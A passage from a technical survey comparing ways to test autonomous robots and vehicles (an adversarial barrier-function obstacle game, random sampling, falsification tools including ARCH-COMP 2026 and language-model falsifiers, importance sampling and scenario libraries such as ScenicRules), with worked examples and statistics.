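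The simulated crash rate also cannot be used as the crash rate on hardware. In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella and Ames (2022) later applied a random-sampling method to the Robotarium. They verified the simulator but found counterexamples on the physical robots.

### Later studies

No later study seems to have run the barrier game on a robot and compared it with simpler obstacles. Akella's thesis repeats the two quadruped runs without adding a baseline, and it warns that passing a difficult test does not verify a system.

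Related work from the same laboratory used other methods. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) again used the Robotarium and a quadruped in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, but verified controllers by measuring how far the simulator differed from the hardware. Graebener and colleagues tested quadrupeds with their graph-based method.

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) is a close parallel. It computes obstacle positions meant to delay a robot and tries them on real machines. The largest delay, 10 seconds on average, came in a tunnel, where the obstacle forced the robot onto a completely different route. The comparison runs had no interference, so the difference measures the delay from meeting an obstacle and doesn't isolate how much computing its position added.

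Tests that react to the system can be compared with random testing. In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018) derived such tests for a safety-critical component of a satellite system. The tests could detect bugs that random testing had difficulty finding.

### An experiment that would isolate the game

The missing experiment would use one robot with one controller and give each start and goal to three obstacle policies:

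- The game policy solves the minimax problem at every update and sends the obstacle to the solution.
- The random policy draws a destination from the same permitted positions, drives there and draws again.
- The blocking policy heads for the permitted point closest to the robot on its straight line to the goal.

All three obstacles would have the same starting position, top speed, minimum distance and update interval, and each policy would get the same number of runs. The random obstacle should keep its destination until it arrives. If it drew a new one at every update, its movements would largely cancel out and keep it in one area, which would make the game look better than it is. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) offers a model for fair random draws in drone tests. Its generator accepts only non-overlapping obstacles that lie entirely within the permitted zone.

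On an open floor with one obstacle, the game policy and the simple blocking policy would send the obstacle to almost the same point, so the 2020 set-up can't show whether the game policy is better. The experiment also needs layouts where the two policies would move the obstacle differently. The small walled grid with two exits is one, if the game policy plans six steps ahead.

A fourth policy could block the path the robot usually takes. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, places obstacles in the space the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration. For a mobile robot, the twenty recorded runs would show that path. This policy would be good at exposing a robot that repeats a memorised detour, but the tests would no longer be independent of the controller.

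The experiment must also check that the tests are passable, since an adversarial policy could otherwise win by making success impossible. *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* (2026) includes a problem in its evaluation only if an established planner can solve it within 60 seconds, so failures reflect the tested planner's limits. For an obstacle that reacts to the robot, a reference controller would have to run live against each policy, and its success rate should appear beside the tested robot's crash rate.

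Experimenters should use contact sensors or measured distances to identify crashes, and should compute the robustness of every run from the known specification. A real deadline would also let them count late arrivals, which neither existing study could do.

Twenty runs per policy would be too few to compare crash rates. If the game caused seven crashes and the random obstacle two, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in eight if the policies were equally dangerous. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between crash rates of 35 and 20 per cent would require about 140 runs per policy. That many runs would be manageable in simulation, and a smaller set on hardware could check whether the policies rank the same way.

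The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with faults deliberately built into the controller, such as a delayed reaction or a tendency to freeze near obstacles. If random obstacles expose the delayed reaction as often as the game does, the quadruped's failure is weak evidence for the game. If the blocking rule does as well as the game in every layout, testers should use the rule, which needs no barrier functions. The game would be worth the extra computation if it found more avoidable failures in layouts where the straight line to the goal is a poor guide.

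## Comparison with random sampling and with search that runs the actual controller

A tester can also find failures without a game. The simplest way is to draw obstacle positions at random, run the robot and count how often it fails. Another is to simulate the actual controller repeatedly, using each result to choose the next test.

### What random runs can establish

Suppose the robot fails each independent run with probability $p$. It then passes $N$ runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. If that is below 5 per cent, $N$ passes would be a surprising result, so a tester who sees them can reject this value of $p$ with 95 per cent confidence. The largest value the tester cannot reject is

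$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit is the same for any controller and any number of test parameters, but it applies only to the distribution of conditions the tester sampled from. If the tester spreads obstacles evenly over the floor and real obstacles cluster in doorways, the robot may fail far more often in use than in the tests. A limit from simulated runs likewise applies only to the simulator.

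Random sampling is slow to find rare failures. If 0.1 per cent of samples lead to a failure, finding the first failure takes 1,000 runs on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 runs contain none.

Seven of the twenty adversarial Robotarium tests by Akella and colleagues ended in a crash, but this doesn't mean that the robot would crash in 35 per cent of ordinary runs. The failure rate in use is a sum over situations:

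$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{fail} \mid s)$$

The tests estimate $P(\text{fail} \mid s)$ for one situation, in which a second robot keeps heading for a point in front of the tested one. This situation adds 3.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate if it occurs in one run out of ten, but only 0.0035 points if it occurs in one run out of 10,000. The crash count can't be used to estimate how often the situation occurs, because the tester chose it.

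### How falsification works

Falsification is a search for a test that the actual system fails, usually in simulation. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose the test parameters $d$.
2. Simulate the system, including its controller, with those parameters.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting trajectory.
4. Stop if the robustness is negative. Otherwise, give the result to an optimiser, which proposes the next $d$.

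The robot with the memorised detour drives in straight lines from $(0,0)$ to $(4,3)$, then to $(8,3)$ and down to the goal at $(8,0)$. Suppose a simple optimiser starts with the obstacle at $(4,0)$ and moves it north in half-metre steps as long as the robustness doesn't rise. The clearances in the table cover the whole path, including the stretches between recorded positions.

| Simulation | Obstacle | Smallest clearance (m) | Robustness |
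|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | (4, 1.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | (4, 2) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The fifth simulation is a counterexample. The first two simulations have the same robustness even though the clearance shrank by 40 centimetres, because robustness is the smaller of the clearance and the goal margin, and the goal margin is 1. An optimiser that required an improvement at every step would have stopped after the second simulation.

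Real optimisers handle such flat stretches in different ways. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) divides them into active and passive methods. Active methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, fit a statistical model of how $d$ affects robustness and use it to pick the next test. Passive methods build no such model. For instance, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates the best tests so far, and simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse test to escape a local optimum.

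### What each method needs and what a failure means

| | Random sampling | Falsification | Minimax game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | A way to run the system and judge the result | A simulator that runs the actual controller, and a score such as robustness | A model of the robot's motion, its motor limits and barrier functions |
| Runs needed to choose a test | None | From one to thousands | None, apart from the demonstrations in the 2020 version |
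| Obstacle during the run | Fixed or moving | Usually fixed or on a planned path, sometimes reactive | Fixed or reactive |
| What a failure shows | The system can fail, and roughly how often under the sampled conditions | The simulated system fails this particular test | The system fails a test chosen to be hard for any safe controller |

A falsifier runs the controller but doesn't need access to its code, so it can test a neural network as easily as a hand-written program. But it needs many runs, and hundreds of trials on a physical robot would be slow and could damage it. Falsification therefore depends on a simulator, and a failure found in simulation may not recur on the hardware. The obstacles generated by the game can be tested directly on the hardware, as they were with the quadruped.

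A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If 299 randomly sampled tests all pass, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. This limit doesn't apply when an optimiser chooses the tests, because each choice depends on earlier results.

A falsifier, like the game, will accept an obstacle on top of the goal unless the tester rules it out.

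Most falsifiers fix the whole test before the run. Some build a run piece by piece, trying different disturbances from the same intermediate state. According to Elimelech and colleagues, these piece-by-piece methods suit requirements that a robot can break partway through a run, such as avoiding collisions, but not requirements to reach a goal.

### Flaws that one method finds and the other misses

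Falsification finds the memorised detour, a flaw that a static game misses. Suppose the tester must fix the obstacle's centre on the line $x = 4$ before the run. The robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second and the slope of the barrier condition is 0.1. At the start, an obstacle at $(4,0)$ limits the robot's best safe progress to 0.3 metres per second, while one at $(4,2)$ allows 0.47 because the robot can veer south. The tester in the game therefore chooses $(4,0)$, and the robot passes with a robustness of 1. The falsifier needed only five simulations to find the failure at $(4,2)$, an easy position for almost any other controller.

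A moving obstacle would probably catch this robot anyway by getting in front of it on the last stretch to the goal. A blind spot on the robot's left would be harder for the game to expose, because the game keeps sending the obstacle to a point in front of the robot.

For the reverse case, suppose a robot steers around anything that blocks its path, but a bug makes it drive straight ahead the third time its path is blocked in one run. A single fixed obstacle blocks the path only once, so a falsifier that searches over fixed positions will never find the bug, however many simulations it runs. If the game's obstacle is fast enough, it moves back in front of the robot after each evasion and triggers the bug on the third block.

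The falsifier could search over obstacle movements instead. But if the obstacle can move in one of four directions every second, there are about 1.1 trillion possible paths in 20 seconds. Robustness does little to guide this search, since a run in which the obstacle blocks the robot twice needn't have a smaller clearance than a run in which it blocks the robot once. A simple rule that always blocks the robot would also expose the bug, so the method succeeds because the obstacle reacts to the robot, and barrier functions specifically aren't essential.

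Bloem and colleagues planted some faults of this kind in an experiment. They took satellite software that switches between two control units when one reports an error, made small changes to its code and kept the 73 altered versions that violated the specification. They then compared uniformly random inputs with test strategies computed from a game against the specification.

| Tests | Faulty versions detected, out of 73 |
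|---|---|
| Game strategies, 80 steps each | 52 |
| Random inputs, 100 steps | 46 |
| Random inputs, 10,000 steps | 69 |
| Random inputs, 100,000 steps | 69 |

The game strategies detected three faulty versions that random inputs missed even after 100,000 steps. These faults appeared only if a unit reported a minor error, shut down and restarted several times before a severe error or a reset arrived. Random inputs almost never produce that sequence. Another version went undetected in every test because its fault involved a timeout that the specification didn't mention.

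Random testing still found more faults overall and needed much less preparation. Computing the strategies took between three minutes and 27 hours for each combination of fault type and output signal. The two kinds of test worked best together, detecting 72 of the 73 versions. The satellite game has no barrier functions or continuous motion, and the comparison was with random testing, so the result supports reactive tests in general more than it supports the method of Akella and colleagues.

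### Guided search against random sampling in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining continuous physics with discrete decisions. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest falsification results, including a uniform-random baseline. The models include an automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel control, a magnet levitated by a neural network, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. In most, the tester chooses an input signal, such as the throttle position over time.

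Eight tools took part:

- ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the model and checks any failures on the original.
- ATheNA combines robustness with scoring rules that its team wrote after studying each model.
- CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent with feedback on which behaviour is bringing a violation closer.
- FalCAuN learns a simplified state machine and searches it exhaustively for violations.
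- FlexiFal fits a decision tree to simulated runs.
- ForeSee chooses which parts of the formula to concentrate on.
- GLLMPro asks a language model, GPT-5, for promising inputs.
- Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation.

The teams ran ten searches per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. The table covers five requirements under the competition's fixed signal format. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten, then the mean number of simulations in those searches.

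| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After shifting into third gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 10 / 1.5 | 10 / 1.7 | 10 / 4.1 | 10 / 13 | 10 / 1.7 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 / 18.8 | 10 / 22.2 | 10 / 13.7 | 10 / 20.7 | 10 / 1 |
| A timed rule on the gaps between cars | 10 / 37.4 | 10 / 33.4 | 10 / 32.2 | 10 / 4.5 | 7 / 250.9 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, car speed below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 / 472.2 | 4 / 981.8 | 6 / 782.2 | 10 / 53.3 | 9 / 316.7 |
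| Car speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 5 / 1,131.7 | 10 / 30.7 | 10 / 1 |

Random sampling does about as well as most guided tools on the first three requirements because failures are common. The share of inputs that cause a failure is roughly one divided by the mean number of simulations random sampling needs to find one. This is about two thirds for the third-gear requirement, 5 per cent for the engine-speed limit and 3 per cent for the gaps between cars. At these rates, random sampling may find a failure while a guided tool is still collecting its first data. FlexiFal needed 75 simulations on the third-gear requirement, probably because it first builds a data set for its decision tree.

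Guidance matters most for the speed limit of 120. Ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each found no violation, so by the formula for runs without failures, at most 0.02 per cent of inputs violate it. CRLFal found a violation in every search, after about 31 simulations on average.

Guidance can do harm on the requirement with two speeds. A test violates this requirement if the car exceeds 50 and the engine never reaches 3,000 rpm. The robustness is the larger of two numbers, the engine's highest speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the car's highest speed. If the engine reaches 3,400 rpm, the first number is 400 and the second is at most 50. The robustness is then 400 whatever the car's speed, so it doesn't guide the optimiser towards higher car speeds. This may explain why ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo failed in several searches while random sampling, which ignores robustness, always succeeded. ForeSee,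 designed for mixed scales like this, also succeeded every time, with an average of 252 simulations.

Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner, and the comparison isn't quite even. Ψ-TaLiRo shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the gearbox requirements, while CRLFal stopped each search after 100. The means also leave out failed searches, which makes tools that succeed only by luck look better than they are.

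A second Ψ-TaLiRo method, Part-X, estimates the share of inputs that fail. This would be useful when a search finds nothing, but some of the published estimates can't be right. For the requirement with two speeds, Part-X estimates the share at between 3.4 and 19.7 per cent. At that rate, random sampling should need between 5 and 29 simulations on average to find a failure, but it needed 472. Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without analysing them in depth, and until someone explains the discrepancy, random sampling is the safer way to estimate the share.

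### Language models as falsifiers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the STL formula, the input names and ranges, and the ten most recent tests with their robustness. It also lists sampled output values and the moment that determined the robustness. The model outputs one new test, which the simulator runs.

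They gave the method 100 simulations per search and compared it with random sampling and with the best tools from ARCH-COMP 2025, which had up to 1,500. With OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini, it ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, the very first simulation was a failure in all ten searches. Selected results, in the same format as before, show how uneven the method is:

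| Requirement | Language model | Best 2025 tool | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed below 120 for 20 s | 10 / 1.0 | 10 / 4.8 | 0 |
| Minimum gaps between all five cars | 10 / 9.0 | 10 / 110.5 | 7 / 338.1 |
| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 1 / 97.0 | 10 / 2.0 | 10 / 38.6 |
| After shifting into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 0 | 10 / 2.4 | 3 / 932.0 |
| Steam pressure stays within its limits | 0 | 10 / 45.1 | 0 |

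FReaK was the best 2025 tool in all five rows, but it did not enter in 2026. It learns a linear approximation of the system and computes which states that approximation can reach. None of the 2026 tools falsified the steam requirement, so the 2026 results alone don't show everything falsifiers can do.

The language model's advantage comes largely from the signal names. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues hid the formula and the signal names from a smaller model, it needed about 25 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one search out of ten. With that information, it needed 1.4 simulations and never failed. A model given the name "throttle" can try full throttle without braking before it has any data. On the levitating magnet, where the names are less informative, random sampling did far better than the language model. Gear changes are also difficult, because robustness stays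 at fixed levels and so doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a violation.

A model using general knowledge would probably place an obstacle on the straight line to the goal, as the game does. The recorded outputs could be more useful, because after one run of the robot with the memorised detour, a model that sees the robot's path could place the next obstacle on it.

A search that needs fewer simulations isn't always faster. Each step on the gearbox took 82 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini, so the method makes most sense when simulations are slow or expensive. Larger models that reasoned for longer generally needed fewer simulations, and current models may well improve on these results.

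### Search by moving obstacles

The experiment by Elimelech and colleagues is closer to the minimax tester's problem. They placed three round obstacles on a winding track so that a simulated car would crash. A neural network controlled the car using images from a forward-facing sensor.

The method builds a tree of test environments. It picks an environment already in the tree, moves some of the obstacles and simulates the car again. If the car would first detect the change ten seconds into the run, everything before that stays the same, so the simulation can start at that point. The most elaborate version gives priority to environments in which the car came close to a collision, but also explores unfamiliar ones.

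There was no fixed budget. Each of 20 searches per method continued until it found a crash, and the table gives the averages.

| Method | Environments tested | Controller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree, random choices | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree, most elaborate version | 89 | 4,524 |

The genetic algorithm tested slightly more environments than random sampling did, but with only 20 searches the difference is not meaningful. The number of random draws before a failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. If the other methods vary similarly, even the advantage of Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance. The elaborate tree's advantage is about twice its standard error, which is better evidence but still not strong. The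 tree's saving in controller calls is larger because it reuses the unchanged beginnings of runs.

Elimelech and colleagues don't report whether another controller could have avoided the crashes. Three obstacles in a row across the track would leave gaps of about 0.25 units, so the car, which is 0.2 units wide, could in principle fit through. But its limited steering might make some layouts impossible to pass.

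### An attacker that reacts, with a check on validity

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines falsification with a reactive opponent. It first trains an attacking car by reinforcement learning against the actual controller on a simulated two-lane highway. The attacker can change lanes, speed up or slow down in response to the tested car. A genetic algorithm then varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds while replaying the attacker's successful moves. The tested car still reacts in this stage, but the attacker no longer does.

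The method counts only valid failures, using STL rules to discard any crash in which the attacker cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the back of the tested car. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres, which is a fixed 5 metres plus the 5 metres a car covers during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With the 0.6-second delay that Zeng and colleagues assumed in their driving tests, it would be 20 metres. Some of the crashes counted as valid would therefore be invalid under a longer but still reasonable reaction time.

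Humeniuk and colleagues gave every method 4,000 test executions and repeated each experiment at least ten times on two learned controllers. Dynasto used 3,000 executions for training and 1,000 for the starting conditions. A genetic algorithm that planned the attacker's moves in advance found more valid failures than random moves or an earlier reinforcement-learning attacker rewarded for any crash. An attacker rewarded only for valid crashes did better still, and Dynasto found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than that attacker.

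Random sampling did much better against the genetic algorithm when kinds of failure were counted instead of individual failures. In this test, random starting conditions replaced the genetic algorithm in the second stage, and crashes were grouped by their sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. For one controller, the genetic algorithm had found 31 per cent more failures than the random version but only about 10 per cent more groups, and the difference in groups was not statistically significant. The roughly 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns, including failing to brake behind a slowing car and changing lanes into the car alongside. An engineer deciding what to repair would have learned nearly as much from random starting conditions, as long as the trained attacker was still used.

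Solving the game requires none of the 3,000 training runs, and the calculation could be reused for another controller of the same machine. Unlike the game, Dynasto's attacker can learn this controller's particular weaknesses. Both controllers drove poorly and had only brief training, so the failure counts don't indicate how the method would perform against a commercial system.

### From found failures to a failure rate

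Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. Let $p_0(d)$ be the probability of the test parameters $d$ in ordinary use, and $q(d)$ the probability with which the tester chooses them. The tester draws $N$ tests from $q$ and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}} \frac{p_0(d_i)}{q(d_i)}$$

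The fraction is a weight that corrects for how common the tester made each situation. If the tester made a situation 500 times as common, a failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose that in ordinary use, one run in 1,000 has an obstacle near the memorised detour. A falsifier has found failures there, so the tester puts the obstacle near the detour in half of 100 new tests. Within each half, the obstacle positions keep their ordinary proportions. Each failure near the detour has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 40 of the 50 tests near the detour fail and the other 50 all pass, the estimated failure rate is $40 \times 0.002/100$, or 0.08 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary random sampling would need about 83,000 runs for the same precision.

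The tester must draw new tests, because the probability that the falsifier's search picks any given test is unknown. The failures it finds only show where to sample more often. The cross-entropy method, which Elimelech and colleagues class as a form of importance sampling, automates this by repeatedly shifting the sampling distribution towards the tests with the worst results.

The method fails badly if the tester concentrates on the wrong place. Suppose the robot also fails in 1 per cent of the situations away from the detour. There is still a 61 per cent chance that all 50 tests there pass, in which case the estimate would be about 0.08 per cent when the true rate is 1.08 per cent, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the missed failures. If one of those tests did fail, its weight of about 2 would add two percentage points to the estimate. Taking a fixed share of tests from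 the ordinary distribution limits the weights (with a fifth of the tests, no weight can exceed 5), but it can't guarantee that the sample includes a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

The minimax game doesn't supply the probabilities that importance sampling needs. For a given state, its solution is always the same obstacle position, so every other position has zero probability and the estimate omits any failures there. A tester could add randomness by drawing positions around the game's solution and mixing in ordinary ones. The tester would also need to know $p_0$, which describes how obstacles normally behave around the robot.

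Moving obstacles make the weights unstable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its moves. Suppose the obstacle chooses between two moves 20 times in a run. Each move has a probability of 0.5 in ordinary use, but the tester gives the more dangerous one a probability of 0.9. A run with 20 dangerous moves has a weight of about 0.000008, while a run with 20 harmless ones has a weight of about 95 trillion. A few unusual runs can then determine the estimate. The tester can avoid this by randomising only a few choices, such as the obstacle's starting point and speed, and using a fixed rule for the rest of its movement. The resulting failure rate applies only to obstacles that follow that rule.

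## Comparison with scenario libraries

A tester can also reuse situations from a scenario library, a stored collection of situations that somebody has already described, such as a car pulling in just ahead or a child running after a ball. Most companies that develop automated cars keep one, according to *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

### How a library is built

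Recorded traffic shows how people drive and how often each situation arises, but it contains few crashes. Accident records fill part of that gap. For example, the US road-safety agency NHTSA has published a summary of typical situations just before a crash. Traffic rules and expert judgement can supply situations missing from both.

Scenario libraries usually specify each entry at three levels. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) credits this scheme to the PEGASUS project. The functional level describes the scenario in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". The logical level adds ranges, such as a gap of up to 90 metres. The concrete level fixes one value in each range, and only then can a simulator run the test.

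Not every combination of values deserves a test. Feng and colleagues rank them by a measure they call criticality. With $d$ for the test parameters, it is

$$V(d) = P(d)\,P(S \mid d)$$

The first factor, exposure, is how often the situation occurs on the road. The second is the probability that a surrogate, a simple model of an ordinary driver, would crash in it. The example given for including exposure is a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but far too rare to be useful in judging how well the car drives. The minimax game does not account for exposure, so its adversary will select a meteor strike if the tester permits one.

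### One cut-in, from the road to the test

In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019), Feng, Feng and colleagues built a library of cut-ins from the records of 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Sensors on these cars measured the distances to other vehicles and to the lane markings ten times a second. Whenever another car crossed the marking and became the car in front, the researchers noted the gap and the difference in speed. They found 414,770 such events and sorted them into 3,420 combinations of gap and speed difference. A combination's exposure is its share of the events.

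Their surrogate was a standard car-following model, fitted to human driving, that brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. They assumed that the other car keeps a constant speed after cutting in. The model is deterministic, so its crash probability for each combination is either 0 or 1. A combination's criticality therefore equals its exposure if the model crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The library consists of the 184 combinations whose criticality was above a threshold.

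Suppose the library contains a scenario with a gap of 8 metres and the tested car closing at 8 metres per second. The simulation starts as the other car crosses the lane marking, and a gap below 1 metre counts as an accident. The surrogate cannot pass, because even if it braked fully at once, it would close the entire 8 metres before matching the other car's speed. A car that immediately braked at 6 metres per second squared would close only 5.3 metres and would pass.

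For each evaluation, the tester draws 95 per cent of the tests from the library, in proportion to criticality, and the rest at random from outside it. Importance weights then convert the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues compared this method with drawing every test from ordinary traffic, running both until they reached the same precision. They also applied it to two other tasks, with 10 per cent of the tests from outside the library. All the tested cars were simulated.

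| Task | Tests with the library | Tests drawn from ordinary traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 51 | 96,300 | 1,888 |
| Reach a highway exit | 2,600 | 660,000 | 255 |
| Follow a car for 30 seconds | 50 | 18,750,000 | 375,000 |

These savings depend on the tested car failing in roughly the same scenarios as the surrogate. Of 51 cut-in tests, two or three on average come from the 3,236 combinations outside the library, and there is a 7 per cent chance that none do. If a car has an unusual fault in just one of those combinations, and that combination accounts for one cut-in in 1,000, the 51 tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single short evaluation can be badly wrong.

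The robot with the memorised detour has this kind of fault, and a library built around a sensible driver would miss it, as the static game did. Feng and colleagues attribute the estimate's variance to the mismatch between the surrogate and the tested car. A follow-up with the same main title, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), set out an adaptive framework for building libraries.

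The difficulty measure in the highway-exit task is closer to the game's. Feng and colleagues measured how many combinations of time and place would let the car change lanes safely before its exit. A situation with fewer combinations is harder, whatever controller the car has. This measure covers the whole manoeuvre, unlike the game's, which covers only the next instant. However, Feng's group used it only to guide the search for hard situations, and still ranked the results with a surrogate.

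In the car-following task, the car in front draws an acceleration at random every second, with probabilities that depend on its speed, the gap and the closing speed. In one dangerous state, with a gap of 6 metres, the most likely choice was to brake at 3.4 metres per second squared. A tester that maximised only difficulty would have chosen the maximum of 4, but drivers brake that hard less often.

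### ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a more recent library, pairs each scenario with a ranked list of driving rules. The scenarios are short programs in Scenic, a language that describes the road layout, the behaviour of each road user and the ranges of values such as speed. The library contains 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. For the near-accidents, a language model turned summaries of California collision reports into programs, most of which needed only minor corrections.

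Chang and colleagues chose the common scenarios by coding each possible layout as a list of attributes and repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen. For scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, they chose 100 of the 3,232 layouts, and every layout left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of its seven attributes. This coverage is weaker than it may appear, because each other road user has only two attributes, its position relative to the tested car and its manoeuvre. Changing two attributes can therefore replace a car driving straight ahead with an oncoming car that turns across the road.

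The 19 rules cover collisions, safe distances, road markings, progress and comfort. Some, such as never hitting a vehicle and eventually reaching the target area, would fit into a timed reach-avoid specification, but their priorities would not. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider. If staying in lane and avoiding the rider were both "always" conditions, no input would satisfy both, and the situation would count as impossible in the minimax game. With priorities, the swerve is the right response and only a minor violation.

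A run's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. A rule with $m$ rules below it in priority has weight $2^m$. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks the first and the last scores 9. Users can reorder whole groups of rules, for instance to put progress above road markings for an ambulance. When people judged which of two drives was better, the standard order agreed with them 81 per cent of the time. A typical individual judge agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

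Chang and colleagues then tested two simulated drivers, a planner with hand-written rules and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each scenario, a search algorithm tried 30 sets of values, using the scores so far to pick the next set. The error is the score divided by its maximum, so an error of 1 means the driver broke every rule.

| Scenarios | Mean error, planner | Mean error, learned policy | Runs with a broken rule, planner (%) | Runs with a broken rule, learned policy (%) |
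|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6 | 96.9 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4 | 97.7 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3 | 96.5 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0 | 92.7 |

The planner did better in common traffic and much worse in near-accidents, so which driver looks safer depends on the choice of entries. ScenicRules has no exposure weights to determine how much each group should count. A run counts toward the high percentages as soon as the driver breaks any rule, however minor, so they aren't crash rates. The search responded to each driver's earlier scores, so the two drivers faced the same programs but possibly with different values.

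### Why a reactive obstacle gives each controller its own test

A fixed concrete entry gives every controller the same starting conditions and the same movements by other road users, whereas a reactive obstacle's movements depend on what the controller does. Suppose an obstacle starts at $(4,0)$ and always moves sideways to stay level with the robot. One controller steers north and another steers south. After five seconds, each robot has moved 1.5 metres sideways, and the obstacle is at $(4, 1.5)$ in the first test and $(4, -1.5)$ in the second.

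The comparison is still unfair if the obstacle replays its path from the first test. The obstacle would be three metres to the second robot's side, leaving the way ahead clear. The robot would pass the test easily, even if it would have failed against the live obstacle. Replays can also cause failures that aren't the tested car's fault. If a recorded car was following closely behind a driver who didn't brake, its replay will hit a tested car that takes that driver's place and brakes.

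Ding and colleagues describe the same trade-off in driving simulators, where fixed trajectories are easier to control and behaviour models are more flexible. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators mostly replay recordings or use simple rules for the other traffic, and neither approach captures how road users respond to one another.

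To rerun a reactive test, the tester must therefore store the obstacle's rule and not just its path. For the minimax game, the record should include:

- the starting states and the permitted obstacle positions at each moment;
- the barrier functions, their slopes and the number of steps the game looks ahead;
- the obstacle's top speed and how often it receives a new destination;
- the solver, its starting guess, its random seed and how it breaks ties;
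- the versions of the controller and simulator, and time-stamped paths of both the robot and the obstacle.

A steep slope gives most obstacle positions the same score, so the solver's arbitrary tie-breaking determines what the robot faces for most of the run. The two quadruped runs diverged despite having the same start, so even a complete record won't reproduce a hardware run exactly.

A fair comparison gives each controller many live runs from the same starting states and counts failures per run. Adjusting for how hard each run turned out to be can penalize good driving, because avoiding hard situations is part of the skill being tested. Suppose that, in 20 runs each, the obstacle traps controller A 10 times and controller B, which keeps its distance, only twice. A crashes in two of its trapped runs and B in one. B then has the higher crash rate among trapped runs (50 per cent against 20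 per cent) but the lower crash rate across all runs (5 per cent against 10 per cent).

### Tuning to known tests

Developers who know the tests in advance can train a car to pass them without making it safer, an objection Feng and colleagues raise to any fixed list. Testers can make answers harder to memorise by drawing new parameter values from an entry's ranges, and they can also keep some entries secret.

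Memorising obstacle positions doesn't help in the minimax game, because they depend on what the robot does. But developers can learn the rule that the obstacle follows. If the obstacle always heads for a point in front of the robot, a robot could learn to veer north, draw the obstacle after it and then cut back south. This would raise its pass rate without helping it avoid pedestrians, who don't follow the rule. A tester can check for this by adding obstacles that follow other rules or replay recorded movements.

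### What vehicle regulations require

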